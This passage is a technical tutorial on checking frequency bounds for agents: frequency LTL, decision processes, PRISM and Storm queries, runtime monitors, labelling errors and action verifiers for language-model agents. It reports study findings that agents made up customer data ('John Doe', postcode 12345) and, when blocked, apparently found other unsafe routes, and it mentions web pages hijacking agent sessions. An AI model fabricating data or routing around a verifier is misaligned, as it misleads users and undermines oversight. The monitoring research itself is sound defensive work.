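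The calculation is harder to prove correct than it looks, because the truth of f at one position can depend on its truth at another. If F u holds at position 100, for example, it also holds at all earlier positions. The law of large numbers for independent events therefore doesn't apply, so Forejt and Krčál use a version for events whose dependence fades quickly with distance.

The algorithm takes time polynomial in the size of the model and doubly exponential in the length of the formula. The doubly exponential growth matters little for a formula as short as G^0.95 ¬u.

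### Choosing actions in a random environment

In a decision process, the task is to find a controller that satisfies the formula with at least a given probability. The controller may need infinite memory, like the agent in the last section whose offline phases keep doubling. In an example by Forejt and Krčál, a network service must go down for maintenance infinitely often and still handle queries correctly with frequency 1, so it must start maintenance less and less often.

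The synthesis result covers only formulas in which every frequency is 1 and negation applies only to labels. The running time of synthesis also grows polynomially with the model and doubly exponentially with the formula. Such formulas can require unsafe states to have frequency 0, but they can't express a 5% bound.

Forejt, Krčál and Křetínský (2015), in *Controller synthesis for MDPs and Frequency LTL\GU*, allow any frequency, but they forbid U inside G or G^p. F may still appear there. Suppose the random agent's controller can choose at s0 between an ordinary round and an offline round, which takes two states and makes no tool call. The formula

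G^0.98 ¬u ∧ G^0.2 call

requires at most 2% unsafe states and at least 20% tool calls. One call in ten is unsafe, so exactly 20% calls give exactly 2% unsafe states. The controller achieves this by choosing an ordinary round with probability 20/49 each time. If the formula required 21% calls, no controller could satisfy it.

The algorithm has three steps:

1. It translates the formula into a deterministic automaton with conditions on long-run averages. As in a game, the automaton can't guess the future.
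2. It runs the automaton in step with the decision process and finds the *end components*, which are parts where the controller can stay forever and move between any two states. In each of these, the best probability of meeting the conditions on averages and recurring events is either 0 or 1.
3. It computes the highest probability of reaching an end component where the answer is 1.

The whole procedure takes doubly exponential time, but the problem is much easier if the specification consists only of bounds on several averages. *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives* (2011) shows that, in a strongly connected decision process, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether some controller meets all the bounds with positive probability. If such a controller exists, then some controller meets them with probability 1, and for any small tolerance, a memoryless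 controller that chooses at random meets them to within that tolerance.

### What has been settled since 2015

Forejt and his co-authors left open whether an algorithm exists for the full logic on decision processes. *On Skolem-hardness and saturation points in Markov decision processes* (Piribauer and Baier, 2020) showed that such an algorithm would solve the Positivity problem, a famous open question about number sequences.

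In a linear recurrence sequence, each term is a fixed weighted sum of the k terms before it, as in the Fibonacci numbers. The Positivity problem is to decide whether all terms are at least 0. A program that computes the terms one by one will find a negative term if there is one, but nobody knows in general when it can stop checking.

Piribauer and Baier encode a sequence in a decision process with two states, s and t. They choose the transitions so that the advantage of t over s equals the nth term of the sequence when the controller arrives with an accumulated weight of n. Always choosing t is therefore optimal exactly when no term is negative. An algorithm that could decide whether any controller does better than always choosing t would also solve the Positivity problem.

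The problem is already this hard for one fixed formula with a single level of U inside G^p, even if we only ask whether some controller satisfies it with probability 1. If the formula inside G^p is just a U b, the problem can be solved in exponential time. By banning U, the fragment of Forejt and colleagues therefore excludes some solvable formulas along with those that have no known algorithm.

The Positivity problem was still open as of November 2026, according to *Positivity Proofs for Third-Order Holonomic Sequences via Differences Scaled by Rational Functions* (2026). The Skolem problem, the question of whether a sequence ever reaches exactly 0, is no harder than Positivity and was also open. *Conjectural Decidability of the Skolem Problem* (2026) notes that nobody can solve it for all sequences in which each term depends on the previous five. *On quantitative aspects of ideal membership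 certificate and GCD inequality* (2026) reports a proof by Luca, Ouaknine and Worrell that the Skolem problem is decidable if Cramér's conjecture about the gaps between prime numbers is true, but that would not settle Positivity.

A simpler bound requires a controller to keep the ratio balance below a limit at every point, with probability above 95%. This is a probabilistic energy objective. Piribauer and Baier (2023) prove in *Positivity-hardness results on Markov decision processes* that deciding whether such a controller exists is also at least as hard as Positivity.

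| Question | Markov chain | Decision process, best controller |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching an unsafe state | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Expected long-run frequency | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Chance that a ratio balance never exceeds a limit | polynomial memory, for small weights | open, Positivity-hard |
| Frequency LTL, no U inside G | doubly exponential in the formula | doubly exponential time |
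| Full frequency LTL with G^p | doubly exponential in the formula | open, Positivity-hard |

Positivity-hardness doesn't mean that these problems are undecidable, and approximate answers may be enough in practice. Piribauer and Baier cite algorithms that approximate the best probability for a balance with a lower limit.

### Running the checks in PRISM and Storm

PRISM and Storm are model checkers for probabilistic models. Here is the random agent in PRISM's language, with a counter c for the unsafe states before the current one:

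```
dtmc

module agent
  s : [0..3] init 0;
  c : [0..2] init 0;
  [] s=0 -> 0.9:(s'=1) + 0.1:(s'=2);
  [] s=1 -> (s'=0);
  [] s=2 -> (s'=3) & (c'=min(c+1,2));
  [] s=3 -> (s'=0);
endmodule

label "u" = s=2;

rewards "unsafe"
  s=2 : 1;
endrewards
```

The word `dtmc` stands for a discrete-time Markov chain. A query with `=?` returns the number itself instead of comparing it with a bound:

| PRISM query | Meaning | Result |
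|---|---|---|
| `P=? [ F<=19 "u" ]` | chance of an unsafe call in ten rounds | 0.651 |
| `P=? [ G<=10 c<=1 ]` | chance of at most one unsafe state in the first ten | 0.948 |
| `R{"unsafe"}=? [ C<=10 ]` | expected number of unsafe states in the first ten | 0.466 |
| `S=? [ "u" ]` | expected long-run frequency | 0.0476 |

The second query replaces Q on a finite interval. It runs to step 10 because c counts each unsafe state one step late. The last query averages over closed classes, so the user should check whether the model has more than one.

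Hensel, Junges and colleagues (2020), in *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm*, describe a tool that also reads PRISM models and that users can control from Python. Its query for the long-run frequency is `LRA=? [ "u" ]`. According to *A STORM is Coming* (2017), Storm also computes long-run averages on decision processes. To turn the example into one, we replace `dtmc` with `mdp` and split the first command in two, so that a controller chooses the next state:

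```
  [safe]   s=0 -> (s'=1);
  [unsafe] s=0 -> (s'=2);
```

`LRAmax=? [ "u" ]` then gives 1/3 and `LRAmin=? [ "u" ]` gives 0, the worst and best frequencies without probabilities. *MULTIGAIN 2.0* (2023) presents an extension of PRISM for controllers that must meet several requirements at once. The extension maximises a long-run average reward while guaranteeing that an LTL formula holds with a given probability and keeping the frequencies of chosen states within limits.

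Solving the equations exactly for a model with a million states could take about 10^18 steps by the cubic method, so tools usually start with a guess and improve it repeatedly. If they stop when the numbers barely change, the result may still be far from the true values. *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023) gives an example whose correct shares are 1/9, 2/9, 4/9 and 2/9. PRISM's default engine needed about 100 million iterations to reach the right answer. The paper's own methods, which guarantee a chosen precision, also found the right answer.

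The required precision depends on how close the frequency is to the bound. *Accurately Computing Expected Visiting Times and Stationary Distributions in Markov Chains* shows how errors combine. If the chance of entering a class and a state's share within it are each accurate to within 1%, their product is accurate to within 2.01%. The random agent's long-run frequency, 1/21, is below the 5% bound by almost 5% of the bound's value, so this precision is enough to confirm that the agent stays below it.

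## Checking recorded runs and live agents

All the checks so far start from a model. Often there is no trusted model, only logs of past runs and the agent itself. A *monitor* is a program that reads a run one state at a time and reports when the run breaks a bound. It needs only a label on each state that occurs, not a list of possible states or any transition probabilities. However, its results apply only to the runs it has read.

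### What a finite prefix can settle

Once a run contains four unsafe states, it has broken the bound "at most 3", whatever happens next. Violations of gap, window and prefix-ratio bounds are also permanent. But no finite log can confirm or refute a bound on the long-run frequency of unsafe states, because the run could continue with safe states forever, for a frequency of 0, or with unsafe states forever, for a frequency of 1. A log in which 30% of the states are unsafe may still be good evidence against a 5% bound, but only if we assume that the agent will keep behaving as it did.

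| Bound | Violation in a log | What the monitor stores |
|---|---|---|
| Never | any unsafe state | nothing |
| At most k | unsafe state number k + 1 | one counter |
| Gap of d steps | two unsafe states fewer than d steps apart | the time of the last unsafe state |
| At most k in any n | k + 1 unsafe states among n consecutive ones | a queue with the times of the last k unsafe states |
| Prefix ratio | balance above zero | one balance |
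| Ratio with slack | balance above the slack | one balance that never falls below zero |
| Only finitely often | none possible | – |
| Safe again and again | none possible | – |
| Long-run frequency | none possible | – |

This Python function monitors four bounds at once: at most 3 unsafe states in total, a gap of 3, at most 5 in any 100, and a prefix ratio of 1/20.

```
from collections import deque

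count, last, balance = 0, None, 0
recent = deque(maxlen=5)

def step(t, unsafe):                # t = 1, 2, 3, ...
    global count, last, balance
    broken = []
    balance += 19 if unsafe else -1
    if balance > 0:
        broken.append("ratio")
    if unsafe:
        count += 1
        if count > 3:
            broken.append("count")
        if last is not None and t - last < 3:
            broken.append("gap")
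        if len(recent) == 5 and t - recent[0] < 100:
            broken.append("window")
        last = t
        recent.append(t)
    return broken
```

On the four-state agent's worst run, which repeats s0 s2 s3, the function first reports the ratio at step 2, the count at step 11 and the window at step 17. It never reports the gap.

A monitor can check the window by storing five timestamps. The smallest deterministic automaton for the window has about 75 million states, but the monitor only has to keep track of the one it is currently in.

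A monitor can confirm one of these bounds only when the run ends, and then only for that run. A set of logs under-approximates the agent's possible runs, so it can refute the claim that all runs satisfy a bound but can't prove it. Logs can neither prove nor refute a claim about possible futures, such as AG EF plan, because each log records only the branch the agent took.

### Runs of known length

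LTL has a version for finite runs, LTLf, in which G means "until the run ends" and F means "by the end of the run". FG ¬u and GF ¬u are different requirements on infinite runs, but on a finite run both require only that the last state be safe. A designer who copies either formula from an infinite-run specification therefore allows every earlier state to be unsafe.

*A Linear Temporal Logic of Frequencies on Finite Series of Events* (Antonelli, Buda and colleagues, 2026) adds operators to LTLf that compare the share of states so far that meet a condition with a target for the whole run. Two are useful for checking a budget of unsafe states. □_q u means that at least a share q of the states so far were unsafe. ⊙_q u makes the same comparison but divides the number of unsafe states so far by the planned length of the run, which gives the lowest share the run can end with.

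Suppose an agent may enter at most 5 unsafe states in a run of 100. The table shows five possible situations.

| Steps taken | Unsafe so far | Share so far | Lowest final share | At most 5 | Exactly 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 15% | 3% | undecided | undecided |
| 60 | 3 | 5% | 3% | undecided | undecided |
| 70 | 6 | 8.6% | 6% | lost | lost |
| 97 | 1 | 1% | 1% | certain | lost |
| 98 | 3 | 3.1% | 3% | certain | undecided |

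The agent has exceeded the budget exactly when ⊙_(6/100) u holds. On the four-state agent's worst run, this happens at step 17, with 83 steps left. The share of unsafe steps so far is a poor warning, since it can be 15% after 20 steps while the agent can still stay within the budget.

The last column is there because the logic works with exact targets. Antonelli and colleagues prove that a target is still attainable if no outcome has already occurred too often and enough steps remain to make up every shortfall. An upper limit on unsafe states requires only that those states have not already occurred too often.

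They also give a formula for the probability of reaching the target if the steps are independent. Suppose each step is unsafe with probability 5%. If 3 of the first 60 steps were unsafe, the chance of ending with exactly 5 unsafe states is about 28%, and summing the probabilities of all totals up to 5 gives a chance of about 68% of ending with at most 5. At the start of the run, the chance of staying within the budget is 62%, so an agent that is unsafe at exactly the permitted rate exceeds the budget in 38% of runs.

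### Time spent in a condition

The counting operator of *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* sets only lower limits, so we allow at most 5 unsafe states in 100 by requiring at least 95 safe ones. The interval must be [0, 99], because [0, 100] contains 101 steps.

The paper tests the logic on two simulated systems. The first is a small power grid. An industry standard allows the voltage to exceed 1.7 times its normal peak for a total of at most 1.6 milliseconds in any minute, with further limits for lower voltages. The monitor stopped each of 100 one-minute simulations as soon as the verdict was certain. This reduced the simulation time for the full set of limits from 5,370 to 2,975 seconds, and the monitor took about 200 seconds to run.

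In one simulation with two short circuits, the monitor found a violation after less than a tenth of a second. When there was no violation, it had to wait almost until the end of the run to confirm this, because the permitted time was less than 0.03% of the run and a brief fault could still have exceeded it. Whenever the permitted time is a small share of the run, a monitor can detect a violation early but can confirm compliance only near the end.

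The second system is an artificial pancreas, which must keep a patient's blood glucose from being too high for a total of 360 minutes a day (25%). One simulated patient had three high episodes of 170, 130 and 80 minutes, and the monitor reported the violation at about 20:55, during the third. Stopping simulations early saved 17.5% of the simulation time on average, but the monitor used more time than it saved, partly because it also computes how much the signal could change without changing the verdict. For the combined daily limits, it took 92 seconds to save about 1.5 seconds. A plain counter would need much less computing time, though for a real patient the early warning matters more.

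### Deadlines for open-ended obligations

Many safety rules require something to happen eventually, such as a review after every unsafe call. A prefix of an infinite run can never violate such a rule, because the review may still come. A finite run can violate it, but the violation is only certain at the last step.

*SAFEMANIP* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem for simulated robots that handle objects in kitchens and on tables. One of its rules is that an object must settle after the robot releases it. If the monitor could report a violation only in the last frame, no frames would remain for checking whether the robot recovered. *SAFEMANIP* therefore replaces "eventually settled" with "no timeout until settled", where the timeout comes after 100 frames, or five seconds. For the four-state agent, we could likewise require a review within ten steps of an unsafe call.

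The monitor also has to handle runs that end before the robot releases the object. The rule "keep the grasp stable until release" requires a release, so a robot still holding an object correctly when the recording stops would violate the rule. The monitor therefore accepts a grasp that stays stable until either the release or the end of the run.

The usual automaton for such a rule moves to a rejecting location at the first violation and stays there, so it can't detect a second one. To count repeated violations, Huang and colleagues also give each rule a recovery condition and restart the monitor when the robot meets that condition. They then divide the number of violations by the number of times the rule applied, such as the number of grasps or releases, so that a robot can't improve its score by attempting less.

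The ratio of violations to occasions does not necessarily fall as task success rises. Among three versions of one robot model, trained on different data, the success rate ranged from 17.8% to 54.7%, but violations per occasion stayed between 0.049 and 0.055, and the most successful version was no safer per occasion than the least successful.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose a tester records n independent runs and none contains an unsafe state. If a share r of all runs were unsafe, the chance of this result would be (1 − r)^n. For r = 1/1,000, that chance drops below 5% at n = 2,995, so about 3,000 clean runs support a rate below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. In general, n clean runs support an upper limit of about 3/n, and 59 are enough for a limit of 5%. If one run is unsafe, the tester needs about 4,700 runs in total to support the 1 in 1,000 limit.

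The bound should be calculated from the number of runs, not steps, because steps within a run are not independent. Suppose malicious web pages hijack 5% of sessions, and every call in a hijacked session is unsafe. If each session has 100 tool calls, then 5% of all calls are unsafe, yet a sample of 30 sessions has a 21% chance of containing no unsafe call. A clean log of 30 sessions therefore supports a limit of only 9.5% on the share of hijacked sessions, while 3,000 independent calls would support a limit of 0.1% on the share of unsafe calls.

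Survey statisticians correct for such clustering by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of steps per run and ρ is the correlation between two steps of the same run. With 100 steps per run and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 10.9, so 3,000 steps provide about as much information as 275 independent ones. Violations clustered in the kitchen simulator, where a robot that broke the collision rule during a run broke it 3.1 to 4.5 times in that run on average, depending on the model.

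A simple solution is to compute the share of each run spent in unsafe states and treat each run as one observation. Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that the runs are independent, then requires about 15,000 runs to show with 95% confidence that the true average share is at most one percentage point above the measured one. If the shares vary little between runs, with a standard deviation of five percentage points, about 70 runs are enough.

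These calculations assume that the tester fixes the number of runs in advance. A tester who stops as soon as the results look good can't claim 95% confidence unless the test allows early stopping, as the sequential test for probabilistic models does. The recorded runs must also resemble future ones, because a sample of any size can miss an attack that first appears after the recording.

### When the labels are wrong

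A person or program has to label each state in a log as safe or unsafe, and even small labelling errors can reverse the verdict. The random version of the four-state agent is in an unsafe state about 4.8% of the time, so it meets a 5% bound. Suppose a labeller misses 20% of unsafe states and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. It correctly flags 0.8 × 4.8% = 3.8% of all logged states and wrongly flags 0.02 × 95.2% = 1.9%. The measured rate is therefore 5.7%, and the agent appears to break the bound.

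False flags matter more than misses here because there are 20 safe states for every unsafe one, and a third of all flags are wrong. Even an agent that never enters an unsafe state would have a measured unsafe rate of 2%, so no agent could pass a 1% bound with this labeller.

If we know both error rates, we can correct the measured rate by subtracting 2% and dividing by 0.78, which is 1 minus both error rates. This gives 4.8% again. But the correction depends on accurate error rates. If the labeller actually flagged 1% of safe states instead of 2%, the same measurement would mean a true rate of 6%. Estimating a 2% error rate to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 hand-checked safe states.

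No such formula can correct a monitor's verdict on a single run. Suppose an agent makes four unsafe calls and the bound is "at most 3". If the labeller catches each call with probability 80%, it catches all four only 41% of the time. This labeller also wrongly flags about 20 in every 1,000 safe states, so even a perfectly safe agent eventually fails any fixed count bound.

Testers often measure one kind of error much better than the other. Huang and colleagues ran their monitor on recordings of humans operating the robots. A reviewer confirmed all 81 violations it flagged, but checked only 19 of the unflagged cases. None of the 19 was a violation, which is still compatible with a violation rate of up to 15% among unflagged cases. In the kitchen recordings, the monitor flagged 0.73% of cases. If even 1% of the unflagged cases there were violations, the monitor would have missed more violations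 than it found.

A monitor's settings can also change its labels. In the same study, raising the monitor's tolerance for forbidden contact from 20 frames to 40 lowered its agreement with the reviewer from 100% to 75%.

### Blocking unsafe actions

A monitor can enforce a rule if it sees each action before the agent carries it out. AgentSpec is a language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger, such as a call to a certain tool, conditions to check when the trigger occurs, and a response, such as stopping the agent, asking the user or taking a different action. A condition could enforce a bound on unsafe calls by reading a monitor's count of them. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* calls runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety, but notes that its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches of a run.

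*Look Before You Leap* (2026) points out that a verifier that refuses everything is safe but useless. Its verifier inspects shell commands, checking for example that the program exists, the command is well formed and the program accepts the given options. When the evidence is ambiguous, a threshold determines which actions are admitted. The paper recommends the threshold that admits the most correct actions while keeping the rate of silent failures among admitted actions below a limit. That rate is also a conditional ratio, and a verifier can keep it below the limit by admitting very few actions, so a specification should also set a minimum for completed tasks.

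Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) provide the best-known evidence on the downsides of blocking an agent's actions in *The Verifier Tax*. They tested two language models on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated airline and retail customers under written rules. In some of the 2,970 runs, the agent's actions took effect immediately. In others, a second copy of the model checked each action first and could reject up to three per turn. After the third rejection, the agent's last proposed action went through anyway.

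With GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, the verifier intercepted 94.1% of the proposals that broke a rule. But in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and without a violation. The table compares agents without a verifier with agents whose verifier had the written rules.

| Model and tasks | Success, no verifier | Safe success, no verifier | Success, verifier | Safe success, verifier |
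|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* attributes the low figures to blocked agents finding other unsafe routes. The table doesn't support this as the main cause, because safe success was just as rare without a verifier.

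One reason is that a single violation makes a whole run unsafe. If an agent makes ten forbidden proposals and the verifier catches each with probability 94.1%, at least one gets through 46% of the time. Another reason is that over 93% of GPT-OSS-20B's violations on retail tasks involved made-up data. In one run, a customer declined to give identifying details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the system accepted it. Sah and colleagues note that a verifier that only reads text has trouble telling whether an identifier came from the system or the model made it up. They suggest that a program should reject any identifier that didn't appear in an earlier tool result.

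Agents in the study also often failed to recover from an intervention. After policy interventions, they succeeded in 6% to 26% of cases, depending on the setting. After safety interventions, they succeeded in none of the retail cases and 15% to 50% of the airline cases, though some of the airline rates had very large margins of error. More attempts would not have helped much, since only 28 runs reached three rejections in a row and one of those succeeded. Checking every action also multiplied the number of tokens the models processed by 2.0 to 2.8.

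Both models in the study are small, and larger ones may recover better. The researchers used GPT-OSS-20B, one of the two models under test, to check the script that labelled violations. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* gives the finding its lowest certainty rating because nobody has replicated it.

### A bound as a stopping rule

A designer can turn any bound that a monitor can check into a stopping rule, which ends the run before the bound breaks. The choice of bound determines how many runs finish. With a prefix ratio of 5%, the rule would stop the random version of the four-state agent within the first 19 positions in 61% of runs, because the agent makes nine calls there and none of them may be unsafe. A rule with a slack of 26 that counts only from the start of the run would stop at most 5% of runs, however long they last, but it would also allow more than 20 unsafe states in quick succession.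 This rule requires that the balance be able to fall below zero. If the slack has to cover every stretch of the run, the balance can't do so, and the rule eventually stops the agent with probability 1.

Labelling errors make the rule's count of unsafe calls wrong. If the framework misses 20% of unsafe calls and stops the agent at the fifth one it recognises, the agent will have made 6.25 on average by then. If the framework blocks the calls it recognises but lets the agent continue, missed calls can accumulate beyond the budget. An override like the one after three rejections has the same effect.

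Stopping can also cause harm if it leaves a payment half made or a stove on, so the designer has to decide what happens when the budget runs out. The agents in the study seldom found a safe alternative after a rejection, so the framework shouldn't rely on the agent to find one. The framework can hand the task to a person or switch to a mode without unsafe tools, and it should do so while the budget still covers the steps needed for a safe handover.
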